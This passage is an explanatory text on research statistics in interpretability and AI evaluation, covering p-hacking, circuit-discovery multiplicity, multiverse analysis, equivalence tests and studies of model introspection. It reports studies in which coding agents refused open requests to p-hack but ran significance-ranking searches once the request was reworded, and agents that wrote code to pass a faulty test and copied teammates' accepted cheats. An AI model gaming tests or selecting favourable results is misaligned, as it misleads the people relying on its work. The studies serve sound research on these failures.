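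The three psychologists showed this with a real experiment in which students listened to a song and gave their date of birth. Students who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than students who heard a different song (p = 0.04). They got this absurd result by choosing what to control for, leaving out one group, and checking the p-value as the data came in. In their simulations, four ordinary choices together raised the false positive rate from 5% to 61%.

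*p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying this kind of flexibility, reports how often single choices produce a significant result in simulated data with no effect. The rate is 21% for trying several subgroups, 19% for stopping when the result looks good, and 13% for trying several rules for outliers. Applying the package's strategies one after another raises the rate to 51%. The exact figures depend on how many options each simulation tries.

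### Flexibility without intent to deceive

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that researchers who run only one test can still have a multiple comparisons problem if they would have run a different test had the data looked different.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a steering vector makes a model less honest. It has two independent measures of honesty, and the vector affects neither. The team plots both, decides in good faith that the one with the larger shift is more sensitive, and tests only that one at the 5% level. A log of every test would contain only this one, but its result is significant whenever either measure's would have been, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With five measures it would be 23%.

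Interpretability and safety evaluations offer many such choices, and it is usually easy to find an honest reason for changing one.

| Choice | Typical options | A plausible reason to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Any layer, or an average of several | Earlier work found the property in the middle layers |
| Metric | Accuracy, AUROC, change in the output probabilities | The other metric is noisy |
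| Ablation method | Replace a signal with zero, its average, or its value on a similar prompt | Zeros put the model in an unnatural state |
| Threshold | How active a latent must be to count as "on", how many edges a circuit may have | The strict cut-off left too few examples |
| Prompt wording | Several phrasings of one question | The model misunderstood the first version |
| Seed | Different random starting weights or samples of prompts | The first run trained badly |
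| Judge model | Which model grades the answers, and with what instructions | The first judge was too lenient |
| Stopping point | How many prompts or answers to collect | The result was nearly clear |

Eight choices with only three options each allow 6,561 possible analyses. Even a single choice, such as when to stop collecting data, can greatly raise the false positive rate. If a team tests after every 1,000 answers and stops as soon as p ≤ 0.05 or it reaches 10,000 answers, it has about a 19% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist.

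Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Two layers or two metrics often give slightly different true values, and a large sample only measures each more precisely. In the opening case, the 95% interval extends 0.006 on either side of the correlation of 0.02. If the next layer has a correlation of −0.01, the team can report a significant positive or negative relation depending on which layer it picks, and the interval does not account for that choice.

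### 15,840 ways to find a circuit

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter in circuit discovery. The motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. If a company files a circuit as evidence, a second analyst with the same model and software should reach a compatible conclusion.

The study used GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, and the indirect object task from the earlier circuit tests. Mahale combined seven objectives for scoring the model's connections with seven ablation methods, up to four ways of altering the prompts, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt wordings and five seeds. All the options came from published software. A specification is one complete set of these choices.

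Mahale preregistered 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim about where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it has (few, a moderate number or many). The table shows how often two specifications led to different claims.

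| Claim | Which pairs | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and size | All | 73.2% |
| Layers and size | Same metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only | All | 57.3% |
| Layers only | Same number of edges | 27.1% |
| Layers only, for random circuits | Same number of edges | 38.2% |

The most common claim, "early layers, many components", came from 41% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, few components", from 28%. Both claims could be true, although Mahale treats them as contradictory. The ten most important edges might lie in late layers while most of the top 10,000 lie in early ones. Ten and 10,000 were the two most common circuit sizes, so the 27.1% is a fairer measure of disagreement than the 73.2%.

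That lower figure also averages over circuits of different sizes. All circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, which pulls the average down. At each size up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. (The claims compared here include the size class, which makes little difference once the number of edges is fixed.) Circuits small enough for a person to study are therefore less consistent than the average suggests.

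The comparison with random circuits also depends on circuit size. When Mahale pooled all sizes, random circuits looked more consistent than discovered ones, with 67.7% of pairs disagreeing instead of 73.2%. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component of the model, so all such circuits lead to the same claim. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits were more consistent, with 27.1% of pairs disagreeing, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The discovered circuits contain real information about where the behaviour lies, although two analysts could still easily disagree about it.

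Mahale also measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level for circuits of the median size, but half of all pairs had an overlap of 0.04 or less. Differences in circuit size explain some of these low values, since a ten-edge circuit entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an index of only 0.001.

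Mahale tested whether circuits that look different do the same job by recording which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

The study has one author, one small model and one task. Specifications that used comprehensiveness (how much performance drops without the circuit) almost always produced a claim, while 78% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) produced none and were discarded. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%. Because the metric was the most influential of the seven choices, a different discard rule could have changed the headline figure noticeably. The grid also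 gives equal weight to every combination, including some that few researchers would choose. Mahale had preregistered a repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it in August 2026.

### Circuits from resampled data

Even with every setting fixed, a circuit depends on the prompts researchers use to find it. A typical method scores each edge by how much the output changes when the edge carries the signal from an altered prompt. It then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied this dependence in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

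An edge's score varies a lot between prompts. When researchers calculated the scores exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its average. Exact calculation is slow, so most researchers use a faster approximation, but the standard deviation of an approximate score was often larger than its average. An edge near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change slightly.

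The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts for each of three tasks and repeated the whole circuit search on each sample. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which means two circuits of 25 edges each would share about 18. With new prompts from the same generator, or with paraphrased prompts, the index was about 0.79, or 22 shared edges. This gap is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data, so 0.56 may exaggerate how unstable the circuits are.

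Changing the method often had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers tried seven configurations on greater-than, another task from the earlier circuit tests. Six of the resulting circuits were about equally accurate, each disagreeing with the full model on roughly 20% of inputs, but they ranged in size from 10 to 28 edges. One of the six had an overlap index of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. Some configurations on the indirect object task had equally low overlap, but this is less worrying because those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so none of them explained it well.

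Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that the index counts all edges equally, so a circuit can score low even when its core edges are stable and only the peripheral ones change.

In Mahale's study, by contrast, fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered the disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The two findings are compatible because a circuit can gain and lose many edges without moving from early layers to late ones, so how stable a finding is depends on how detailed the claim is.

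### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can now carry out a whole data analysis, so researchers can give many of them the same question and see how much the answers vary. Earlier studies did this with people. In one, 164 teams of finance researchers tested the same hypotheses on the same data, and their estimates differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. The study's term for this variation between teams is "nonstandard errors".

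Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents six questions about trends in the trading of a large American stock fund. They extended the work in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026). The agents disagreed despite having about 7 billion rows of data, mostly because of a few identifiable choices. The middle half of their estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 points. Both measures are legitimate, but dollar volume grows faster than share volume when the share price is rising.

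Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports reduced it sharply, but mainly because the agents copied those reports. In trial runs without proper isolation, agents found and copied each other's output. Agreement between agents that have seen each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported a hypothesis, and the variation remained after an audit removed unsound analyses. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that agents reproduce much of the variation among human analysts. Gao and Xiao found that agents used a narrower range of methods than people did, so a set of agents may understate how much a result depends on the analyst.

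#### What makes an agent search for a wanted result

Unlike the studies above, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a reason to prefer one answer. The researchers asked Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did 20 runs under each instruction.

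| Instruction | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| "You believe" the hypothesis and favour tougher immigration laws (paraphrased) | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Explore defensible methods and select the results closest to the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Telling the agents what they believed had little effect, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate one. Telling Claude Code to select favourable results changed nearly all of its conclusions but had little effect on its estimates. The average share of estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. The instruction mainly changed how the runs drew conclusions from their estimates. Half of the runs under the neutral instruction quoted a decision rule they had set in advance,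 such as requiring four of six results to be significant, compared with only two under the selective instruction. Twelve of the 20 plans written under the selective instruction had no rule, and at least ten of those runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

Asher and colleagues studied more direct pressure in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), using 640 sessions on four published papers that had found no effect. According to *p-hacking-skills*, both agents refused when openly asked to produce significant results, and called it misconduct. Both complied when the request was reworded to ask for an "upper-bound" estimate by trying alternative methods and reporting the most significant result. They wrote loops that ran many analyses and ranked them by significance.

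Such a search easily finds a significant result, even when there is no effect. The package includes an artificial dataset with no effect and 25,920 defensible ways to analyse it. About 5% of the analyses are significant, as expected, and the lowest p-value is 0.001. The same full search on 200 other datasets with no effect gave a lowest p-value of 0.001 or less in 64% of them. A shorter search started from the planned analysis and changed one choice at a time until a result was significant. It also succeeded in 64% of cases, after about 25 analyses.

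In both studies, the agents searched because the instructions presented selection as a legitimate part of the task. A user could write such an instruction without noticing the problem, for example by asking an agent to find the layer and metric that "best show" an effect. Both studies used models from earlier in 2026, and newer ones may respond differently. Agents also differ from one another, since Codex changed only slightly in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues.

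### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing or timestamping the hypothesis, sample size and analysis before seeing the results. It addresses forking paths because the data can no longer influence which test the researchers run. Alizadeh and colleagues' results suggest that the plan should also include the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. Mahale went further and wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, so that neither could later look like a surprise.

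A registered plan is harder to trust in AI research than in a clinical trial, because a team can run an evaluation in an afternoon, adjust it until it works, and then register the final version as if it were new. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, describe how easily researchers can tune prompts and settings to get the result they want. They propose registering the analysis for the next model instead, which makes the plan much easier to trust because nobody can tune a prompt on a model that is not yet available. However, a failure to replicate might mean either that the original result was false or that the new model is different.

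Preregistration also doesn't make the chosen analysis the right one. Any of Mahale's 7,561 specifications could have been someone's registered plan. Two honest teams could have registered different specifications and reported circuits in different places, one in the early layers and one in the late layers, without either team having searched for its result. Registration doesn't make a small effect matter either, so the plan should state the smallest effect the team would care about.

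### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis runs every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results, as Mahale did. It can show whether a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, which a single registered analysis cannot. AI agents have made it much cheaper. Gao and Xiao had agents list the choices in ten published studies in management and economics, reject the invalid options, and run the remaining combinations for tens of dollars per paper. The agents reproduced the original estimates in every case. In most of the studies, most of the alternative analyses agreed with the published direction of the effect, but the share that were also significant ranged from zero to 78%.

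These figures depend on which options the agents rejected. In three of the ten papers, the agents rejected the paper's own main choice, which a different reviewer might have kept. A solid result will look fragile if the analysis keeps too many bad options, and leaving out important options will hide fragility. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of 1,120 analytical choices from an earlier study of AI analysts did not fit the fixed list that the study's researchers had used to classify them. One of the missing choices changed a conclusion. Mahale's grid has a similar gap, because the software does not include optimal ablation, a published technique.

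The specifications all use the same data, and many differ only in small details, so 900 significant results out of 1,000 don't amount to 900 confirmations. For this reason, Mahale calculated no p-values across specifications. In a large dataset, a tiny effect may be significant in all 1,000, so the range of effect sizes is more useful than the share that are significant.

Analysts also have to decide what to conclude when the results disagree. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that this question will become more important as agents make these analyses routine. Averaging over all specifications works poorly if they measure different things, as dollar volume and share volume do. It is better to find the choice that makes the results differ and decide which version fits the question.

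### An effect that is hard to miss

Many of these worries matter less when an effect is large. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass that test. In some conditions, the agent could also see its teammates' earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

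Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference of 90 percentage points would be obvious in a sample of 20. But these teams produced their own cheats, so some of the difference may reflect problems that were easier to cheat on. A cleaner experiment planted the cheats and changed only how many the agents saw. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, with 78 agents in each condition.

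Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and a predicted range for the result. The paper labels the pooled analysis of the experiments as a later addition. Readers can compare the plans with the results once Vaid releases the protocols with the published article. Until then, the size of the effects offers some reassurance, because it is hard to imagine a choice of test or outlier rule that would turn no difference into one of 52 or 77 points.

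Choices about the experiment itself still mattered a great deal. Agents working alone, with no teammates' work to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, agents in teams that also had nothing to copy cheated in 4 of 68 cases. A study that included the sentence would have reported a very different rate of spontaneous cheating.

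The choice of model and problem mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On one problem, in networks of 256 agents where nobody posted warnings, one planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within a few rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid would have found no spread if the network experiment had used only the second problem. All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the large effects are solid evidence about that situation but weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

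Smaller differences in the same study are much less certain. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly connected networks and 26% in clustered ones. Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect this difference. The experiment had more than 9,000 agents but only 12 networks.

### Work that starts without a hypothesis

Much interpretability research is exploratory. Researchers look through thousands of latents or follow an odd output without knowing what they will find, so they have no hypothesis to register. Requiring one could push them to ask dull questions or invent a hypothesis after the fact. Sticking rigidly to a plan can also hide a mistake. Mahale's planned comparison with random circuits suggested the wrong conclusion, and only a breakdown by size revealed the error.

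Preregistration still allows unplanned analyses, but researchers must identify them as unplanned. Mahale reported the planned result and the breakdown side by side. When exploring, researchers can log everything they try and set aside untouched data for a final test. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) does this with agents that search for better ways to combine forecasts. The final test helps separate real improvements from methods that only fit the original sample. Researchers can also repeat the whole search on shuffled data, as in the earlier permutation tests.

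Testing a claim on fresh data is easier in interpretability than in most sciences, because a team can often generate new prompts the same day. After exploring freely, the team can write down one claim, such as "ablating this latent lowers the rate of false answers by at least two percentage points", along with the layer, the metric and the judge model, and test it on prompts it has never used. If the team looks at the result, adjusts the metric and wants to test again, it needs new prompts, because the first set has become part of the exploration. New prompts from the same template won't show whether the claim holds for other tasks or models, so if the claim is meant to cover those, the plan has to include them.

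## Reporting how large an effect is

Suppose a team trains a probe to spot false answers and tests it on 2,000 new questions, half of which the model answered falsely. The probe is right 64% of the time, more than 12 standard errors above guessing. Readers need several figures besides the p-value to judge the claim.

| Figure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with its 95% interval | 64% (62% to 66%) | How well does the probe work, and how precisely does the team know this? |
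| Gain over a probe on a network with random weights | 4 points | How much did training add? |
| Gain over a classifier that sees only the words | 1 point | How much do the activations add to the text? |
| Change in the rate of false answers when the team removes the probe's direction from the activations | −0.4 points | Does the model use this information? |

A word classifier with no access to the model's activations is almost as accurate as the probe, so the probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it is a useful lie detector. Each gain also needs its own confidence interval. If exactly one of the two classifiers is right on a fifth of the questions, the interval for the probe's 1-point gain runs from about −1 to 3 points, so the activations may add nothing.

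### Why "small", "medium" and "large" are poor guides

Researchers often describe effect sizes with labels from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. A d (the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The corresponding values for correlations are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The labels don't depend on what the outcome is, and the same difference can get a different label if researchers divide it by a different standard deviation.

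Suppose removing a latent lowers a model's honesty score by 2 points on average. Scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, so Cohen's d is 0.2, a small effect. But if the team scored each prompt with and without the latent, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.98, the change per prompt has a standard deviation of only 10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.98)) = 2 points. Dividing the average drop by this standard deviation instead gives a d of 1.0, a large effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that this paired version of d has no benchmarks of its own. Reporting the drop as 2 points avoids this ambiguity.

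*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a d above 30 for one comparison between two conditions. Each condition had three runs, which differed only through randomness on the provider's servers, so the standard deviation was tiny. The paper warns against treating the figure as a conventional effect size.

Labels such as "large" also hide uncertainty. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) measured how well a direction in a model's activations separated prompts about the model itself from other prompts. The effect size d was 8.87 with ten prompts and 4.27 with 40 (interval 3.08 to 6.51). All of these values are "large", although the first estimate is about twice the second.

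### How averaging and noise change a correlation

Suppose researchers randomly assign 40 schools, each with 100 pupils, to serve normal lunches or lunches with 100 or 200 extra calories, and then compare exam results. The correlation between extra calories and exam scores is 0.05 across the 4,000 pupils but 0.20 across the 40 school averages of the same scores.

A correlation equals the slope of the best-fit line multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the outcome. Averaging within schools leaves the slope unchanged but cancels out much of the variation between pupils. Here it cuts the standard deviation of the scores to a quarter, so the correlation is four times larger. The slope in both analyses is about 0.9 exam points per 100 calories if pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

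The two correlations also provide equally strong evidence. Treating the pupils as independent would give p = 0.002 for the correlation of 0.05, but the lunches differ only between schools, and scores within a school resemble each other slightly (ρ = 0.053). By the earlier formula for the design effect, the 4,000 pupils provide about as much information as 640 independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 across 640 independent pupils and one of 0.20 across 40 schools both have a p-value of about 0.2.

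Measurement noise weakens a correlation in a similar way. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that is not measurement error, and

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If a longer exam raised the reliability of the scores from 0.5 to 0.8, the correlation across pupils would rise from 0.05 to 0.063. Serving 150 or 300 extra calories instead of 100 or 200 would raise it to about 0.075, assuming each calorie had the same effect. Neither change would increase the effect of food on learning.

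The same thing happens with SAE latents. Suppose only 4% of the variance in a latent's activity at one token reflects a stable property of the response, and the rest is noise independent across tokens. Averaging over 100 tokens raises that share to 81%, and a correlation of 0.02 with false answers becomes 0.09. Researchers should therefore report whether they calculated a correlation across tokens, responses or prompts. The figure for responses is more useful for a monitor that flags whole responses, but comparing it with another team's figure for single tokens is misleading.

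### Testing against the smallest effect of interest

Once researchers set a smallest effect of interest, they can test whether an effect is large enough to matter. In an equivalence test, they try to reject every effect at least as large as this bound, in either direction. In a minimum-effect test, they try to reject every effect at or below it.

Lakens describes the most common equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests, one against each bound. For a correlation r, a bound b and n independent examples, the test statistic is

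Z = (artanh r − artanh b) × √(n − 3)

where artanh r is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). This transformation gives the correlation a nearly bell-shaped distribution whose spread depends only on n.

Suppose a latent has a correlation of 0.02 with false answers across 10,000 questions, and the team decided beforehand that a correlation weaker than 0.05 is useless for its purpose.

1. Against zero, Z = 0.0200 × 99.98 = 2.0, so the two-sided p-value is 0.046.
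2. Against 0.05, Z = (0.0200 − 0.0500) × 99.98 = −3.0, so the one-sided p-value is 0.0013.
3. Against −0.05, Z = 7.0, so the one-sided p-value is about 1 in a trillion.

The correlation is significantly above zero and significantly below 0.05, so the effect is probably real but too small to use. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds gives the same answer, because this interval leaves 5% on each side. The table shows other possible results with the same bound.

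| Examples | Observed r | p-value against zero | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.53 | −0.032 to 0.072 | Too little data to tell |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.62 | −0.011 to 0.021 | No clear effect, and too small to matter if there is one |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.004 to 0.036 | Above zero but too small to matter |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.000007 | 0.029 to 0.061 | Above zero, but possibly too small to matter |
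| 10,000 | 0.08 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.064 to 0.096 | Large enough to matter |

With a correlation of 0.045, the ordinary test gives a tiny p-value and the equivalence test fails. Only the minimum-effect test can prove that an effect is useful, and it passes only in the last row. A team could mistake the other two results for that proof.

Equivalence tests with narrow bounds need large samples. According to Lakens, a comparison of two groups needs 429 observations per group for a bound of d = 0.2, and 1,713 for a bound of 0.1, to have 80% power when the true difference is zero. Data that are easy to collect help here, because large samples make it possible to rule out effects large enough to matter.

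#### Choosing the bound

The best reasons for a bound come from the purpose of the study. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale counts as the smallest important difference because patients with back pain report feeling slightly better at that point.

Bounds in AI research are often less well justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a bound of 5 percentage points to compare eight of the best-performing models, and repeats the test with bounds of 3 and 7. It justifies the 5 points partly by pointing to a gap of 30 to 48 points between two tiers of models. But a difference much smaller than that gap can still matter to someone choosing a model. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tests whether nonlinear probes do better than linear ones in ten models. Its bound of 0.03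 is twice the tolerance for treating the best layers as equally good, so it is based on how much results vary, not on how much accuracy anyone needs.

When there is no theoretical or practical reason for a bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. This makes sense in psychology, where the cost of recruiting people limits the sample, but it works badly in interpretability. A team with 100,000 examples has 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.009, which few people would care about.

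Choosing the bound after seeing the data is another researcher degree of freedom, because any result will pass an equivalence test if the bound is wide enough. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, a 2025 literature review, found that some psychologists chose the bound after seeing the data and that others did not make clear when they chose it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its bounds from the data but cautiously interprets them only as the effect sizes that the data exclude. For one difference of 0.21 standard deviations, the data excluded only effects of 0.34 or more, which is far from showing that there was no effect.

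#### A significant effect of almost nothing

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found an effect that was statistically significant but negligible. Ferrara altered the activations of open-weight models and asked the models whether anything had changed. The largest experiment had 11,216 pairs of trials from two models, with one altered and one unaltered run in each pair.

The measure was d′, the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate after each is converted to a position on a bell curve. It was 0.0039 (interval 0.0017 to 0.0062), which is significantly above zero. The AUROC was 0.5007. An equivalence test excluded any advantage over guessing larger than 0.11 percentage points of AUROC, so a monitor relying on these reports would correctly rank at most about one more pair in a thousand than it would by guessing.

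Even this precise estimate depended on how Ferrara handled unreadable answers. Ferrara had dropped pairs with such answers, and counting the answers as "no change" instead moved d′ to −0.12, a shift 32 times the size of the original estimate. The confidence interval does not account for this choice, so the narrow bound applies only to the original scoring rule.

### Whether models' self-reports track their internal states

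If language models could accurately describe their internal states, people could ask a model about its confidence or goals and give some weight to the answer. Researchers disagree about how well current models can do this, and their studies report very different kinds of effects.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that someone might inject a thought into their activations, then added a vector for a concept such as "dust" or "poetry" and asked whether the models noticed anything. Dadfar asked models to write 1,000 observations of their own processing and compared the models' words with measures of their activations. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had models rate their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh,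 Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added controls to earlier experiments, including Lindsey's.

| Study | Sample | Effect | Null or control | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% of injections detected and named | No detections in 100 trials without an injection | Best of several layers and strengths |
| Dadfar, "loop" | 50 runs, Llama 3.1 70B | r = 0.44 with how steady the activations are from token to token | r = 0.05 in 25 runs about other topics | 9 reported tests in the whole study |
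| Dadfar, "shimmer" | 70 pairs of runs with and without steering | r = 0.36 between changes in word use and in how much activations vary | The same measures without steering | Part of the same 9 |
| Martorell and Bianchi | 8 models, 100 ten-turn conversations each | Probe explains 2.0% of the variance in ratings before the question and 13.6% after | The same position in the next turn, without a rating question | 32 pairs of model and state |
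| Singh and colleagues | 5 models, 250 injections and 500 misleading prompts per concept | Models often mistake misleading prompts for injections | Trials with neither | Several layers and strengths, two prompt wordings |

#### Rare detections without false alarms

The model in Lindsey's experiment detected only ten of 50 injections (20%), but it had no false positives in 100 control trials. If injections made no difference, the probability that all ten detections would fall among the 50 injected trials is about 9 in a million. Lindsey reported the best layer and strength, so the 20% is somewhat inflated. However, a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value above 0.05 only if the search had covered more than 5,000 settings.

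With equal numbers of injected and control trials, these rates correspond to a correlation of 0.33 between injection and detection, and an AUROC of 0.60. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A report of an injection is therefore good evidence that one occurred, but because the model misses most injections, a denial is weak evidence that none did.

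A higher detection rate can be much weaker evidence if the false alarm rate is also higher. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model reported an injection in about 40% of injection trials and 42% of control trials, so its answers did not distinguish the two. The finished assistant detected only 10.8% of injections at the same strength, but with no false alarms. Removing a direction linked to refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, which suggests that the low rate is partly due to training that discourages such reports.

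Lindsey's injections might have made the model more inclined to say yes to anything. To check this, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and injections at the same strength did not make it say yes more often. Another possible weakness is that an AI judge scored the answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided a judge in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* by injecting a concept at one of ten tokens and having the model name the position or answer "none". Three small models named the correct position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guesses among the positions. Injecting random directions of the same size gave results below chance.

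The averages in that study combine very different results. With one set of labels, the Llama model named a position in 87% of trials that had no injection. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a calibration run, so their figures overstate performance on ordinary concepts. But they showed that the reports depend partly on 32 attention heads, 3% to 4% of the total. When they replaced the outputs of those heads with outputs from a run without an injection, the models named a position less often.

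Ferrara's near-zero result does not contradict these findings, because it came from models with at most 15 billion parameters and from alterations that represented no particular concept. Lindsey also found such alterations hard to detect, with only 9 detections in 100 trials for random vectors at four times the usual strength. In Ferrara's study, a linear probe could tell altered from unaltered activations with 75% to 96% accuracy, and a model trained to report alterations got all 200 test trials right, so the information was available even though the untrained models' answers did not express it.

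#### What a detection means

Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's result depends on something inside the model, because the text is the same with and without an injection. They question whether the model recognises an injection or only notices that something is odd. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, frequently described these prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

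This is a serious objection to the claim that models monitor their own activations, but the detections are still real. Zou and colleagues count noticing an unusual internal change as a form of introspection if the report depends on the change and doesn't simply translate it into words. More trials of the original experiment would not settle this disagreement, because both explanations predict the same answers. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the activations of the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so those models might do better with three options.

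In other experiments, Singh and colleagues found that a simple baseline could explain apparent introspection. An earlier study had asked models to predict a measure of their own beliefs, taken from their activations and divided into three levels. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for one version of the measure and 54% for another. A linear classifier given only the initial embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 55%. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, which had hundreds of examples to learn from, while the model had 30. The result still shows that a model could succeed at this task without access to its own beliefs.

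#### A moderate correlation with several possible causes

Dadfar's correlation of 0.44 is stronger than the 0.33 that corresponds to Lindsey's result, but it is weaker evidence for introspection. With 50 runs, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.44 is 0.18 to 0.64. The interval for the correlation of 0.36 is 0.14 to 0.55.

All nine tests that Dadfar reported remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. However, the Llama experiments used five groups of words and six measures of activations, which allow 30 pairings. Dadfar chose pairs that made sense together, such as "loop" with repetitive activations, but did not preregister them. A Bonferroni correction for all 30 pairings would set the threshold at 0.0017, and both correlations (p = 0.002) would narrowly miss it. If there were no real relations, the strongest of 30 independent correlations, each measured over 50 runs,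 would average about 0.33 in absolute value.

A control word, "pull", raises a more specific doubt. Its count per run had a correlation of 0.40 with the same measure of repetition. The prompt used "pull" as the name for one numbered observation, so the count partly reflects the length and format of the model's output. If length and format also affect the count of "loop" and the activations, they could produce a correlation of 0.44 without any introspection. Dadfar did not adjust the word counts for length, arguing that deeper self-examination produces longer text.

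The main argument that the relation is specific to self-examination is that the correlation was only 0.05 when the model wrote about roller coasters, knitting and other things with loops. But with 25 runs, the confidence interval for that correlation runs from −0.35 to 0.44. A test of the difference between the two correlations (0.44 for self-examination and 0.05 for things with loops) gives p = 0.10, so the study does not establish that the relation is specific to self-examination.

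Results for a second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, are more convincing on this point. The word "mirror" correlated at 0.62 with slow waves in the size of the activations when the model examined itself, and at −0.09 when it wrote about lakes and glass. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of 0.002, and adjusting the waves for length barely changed the first correlation, to 0.60. But Qwen's results involve different words and mostly different measures from Llama's, so they do not replicate the relation between "loop" and repetition.

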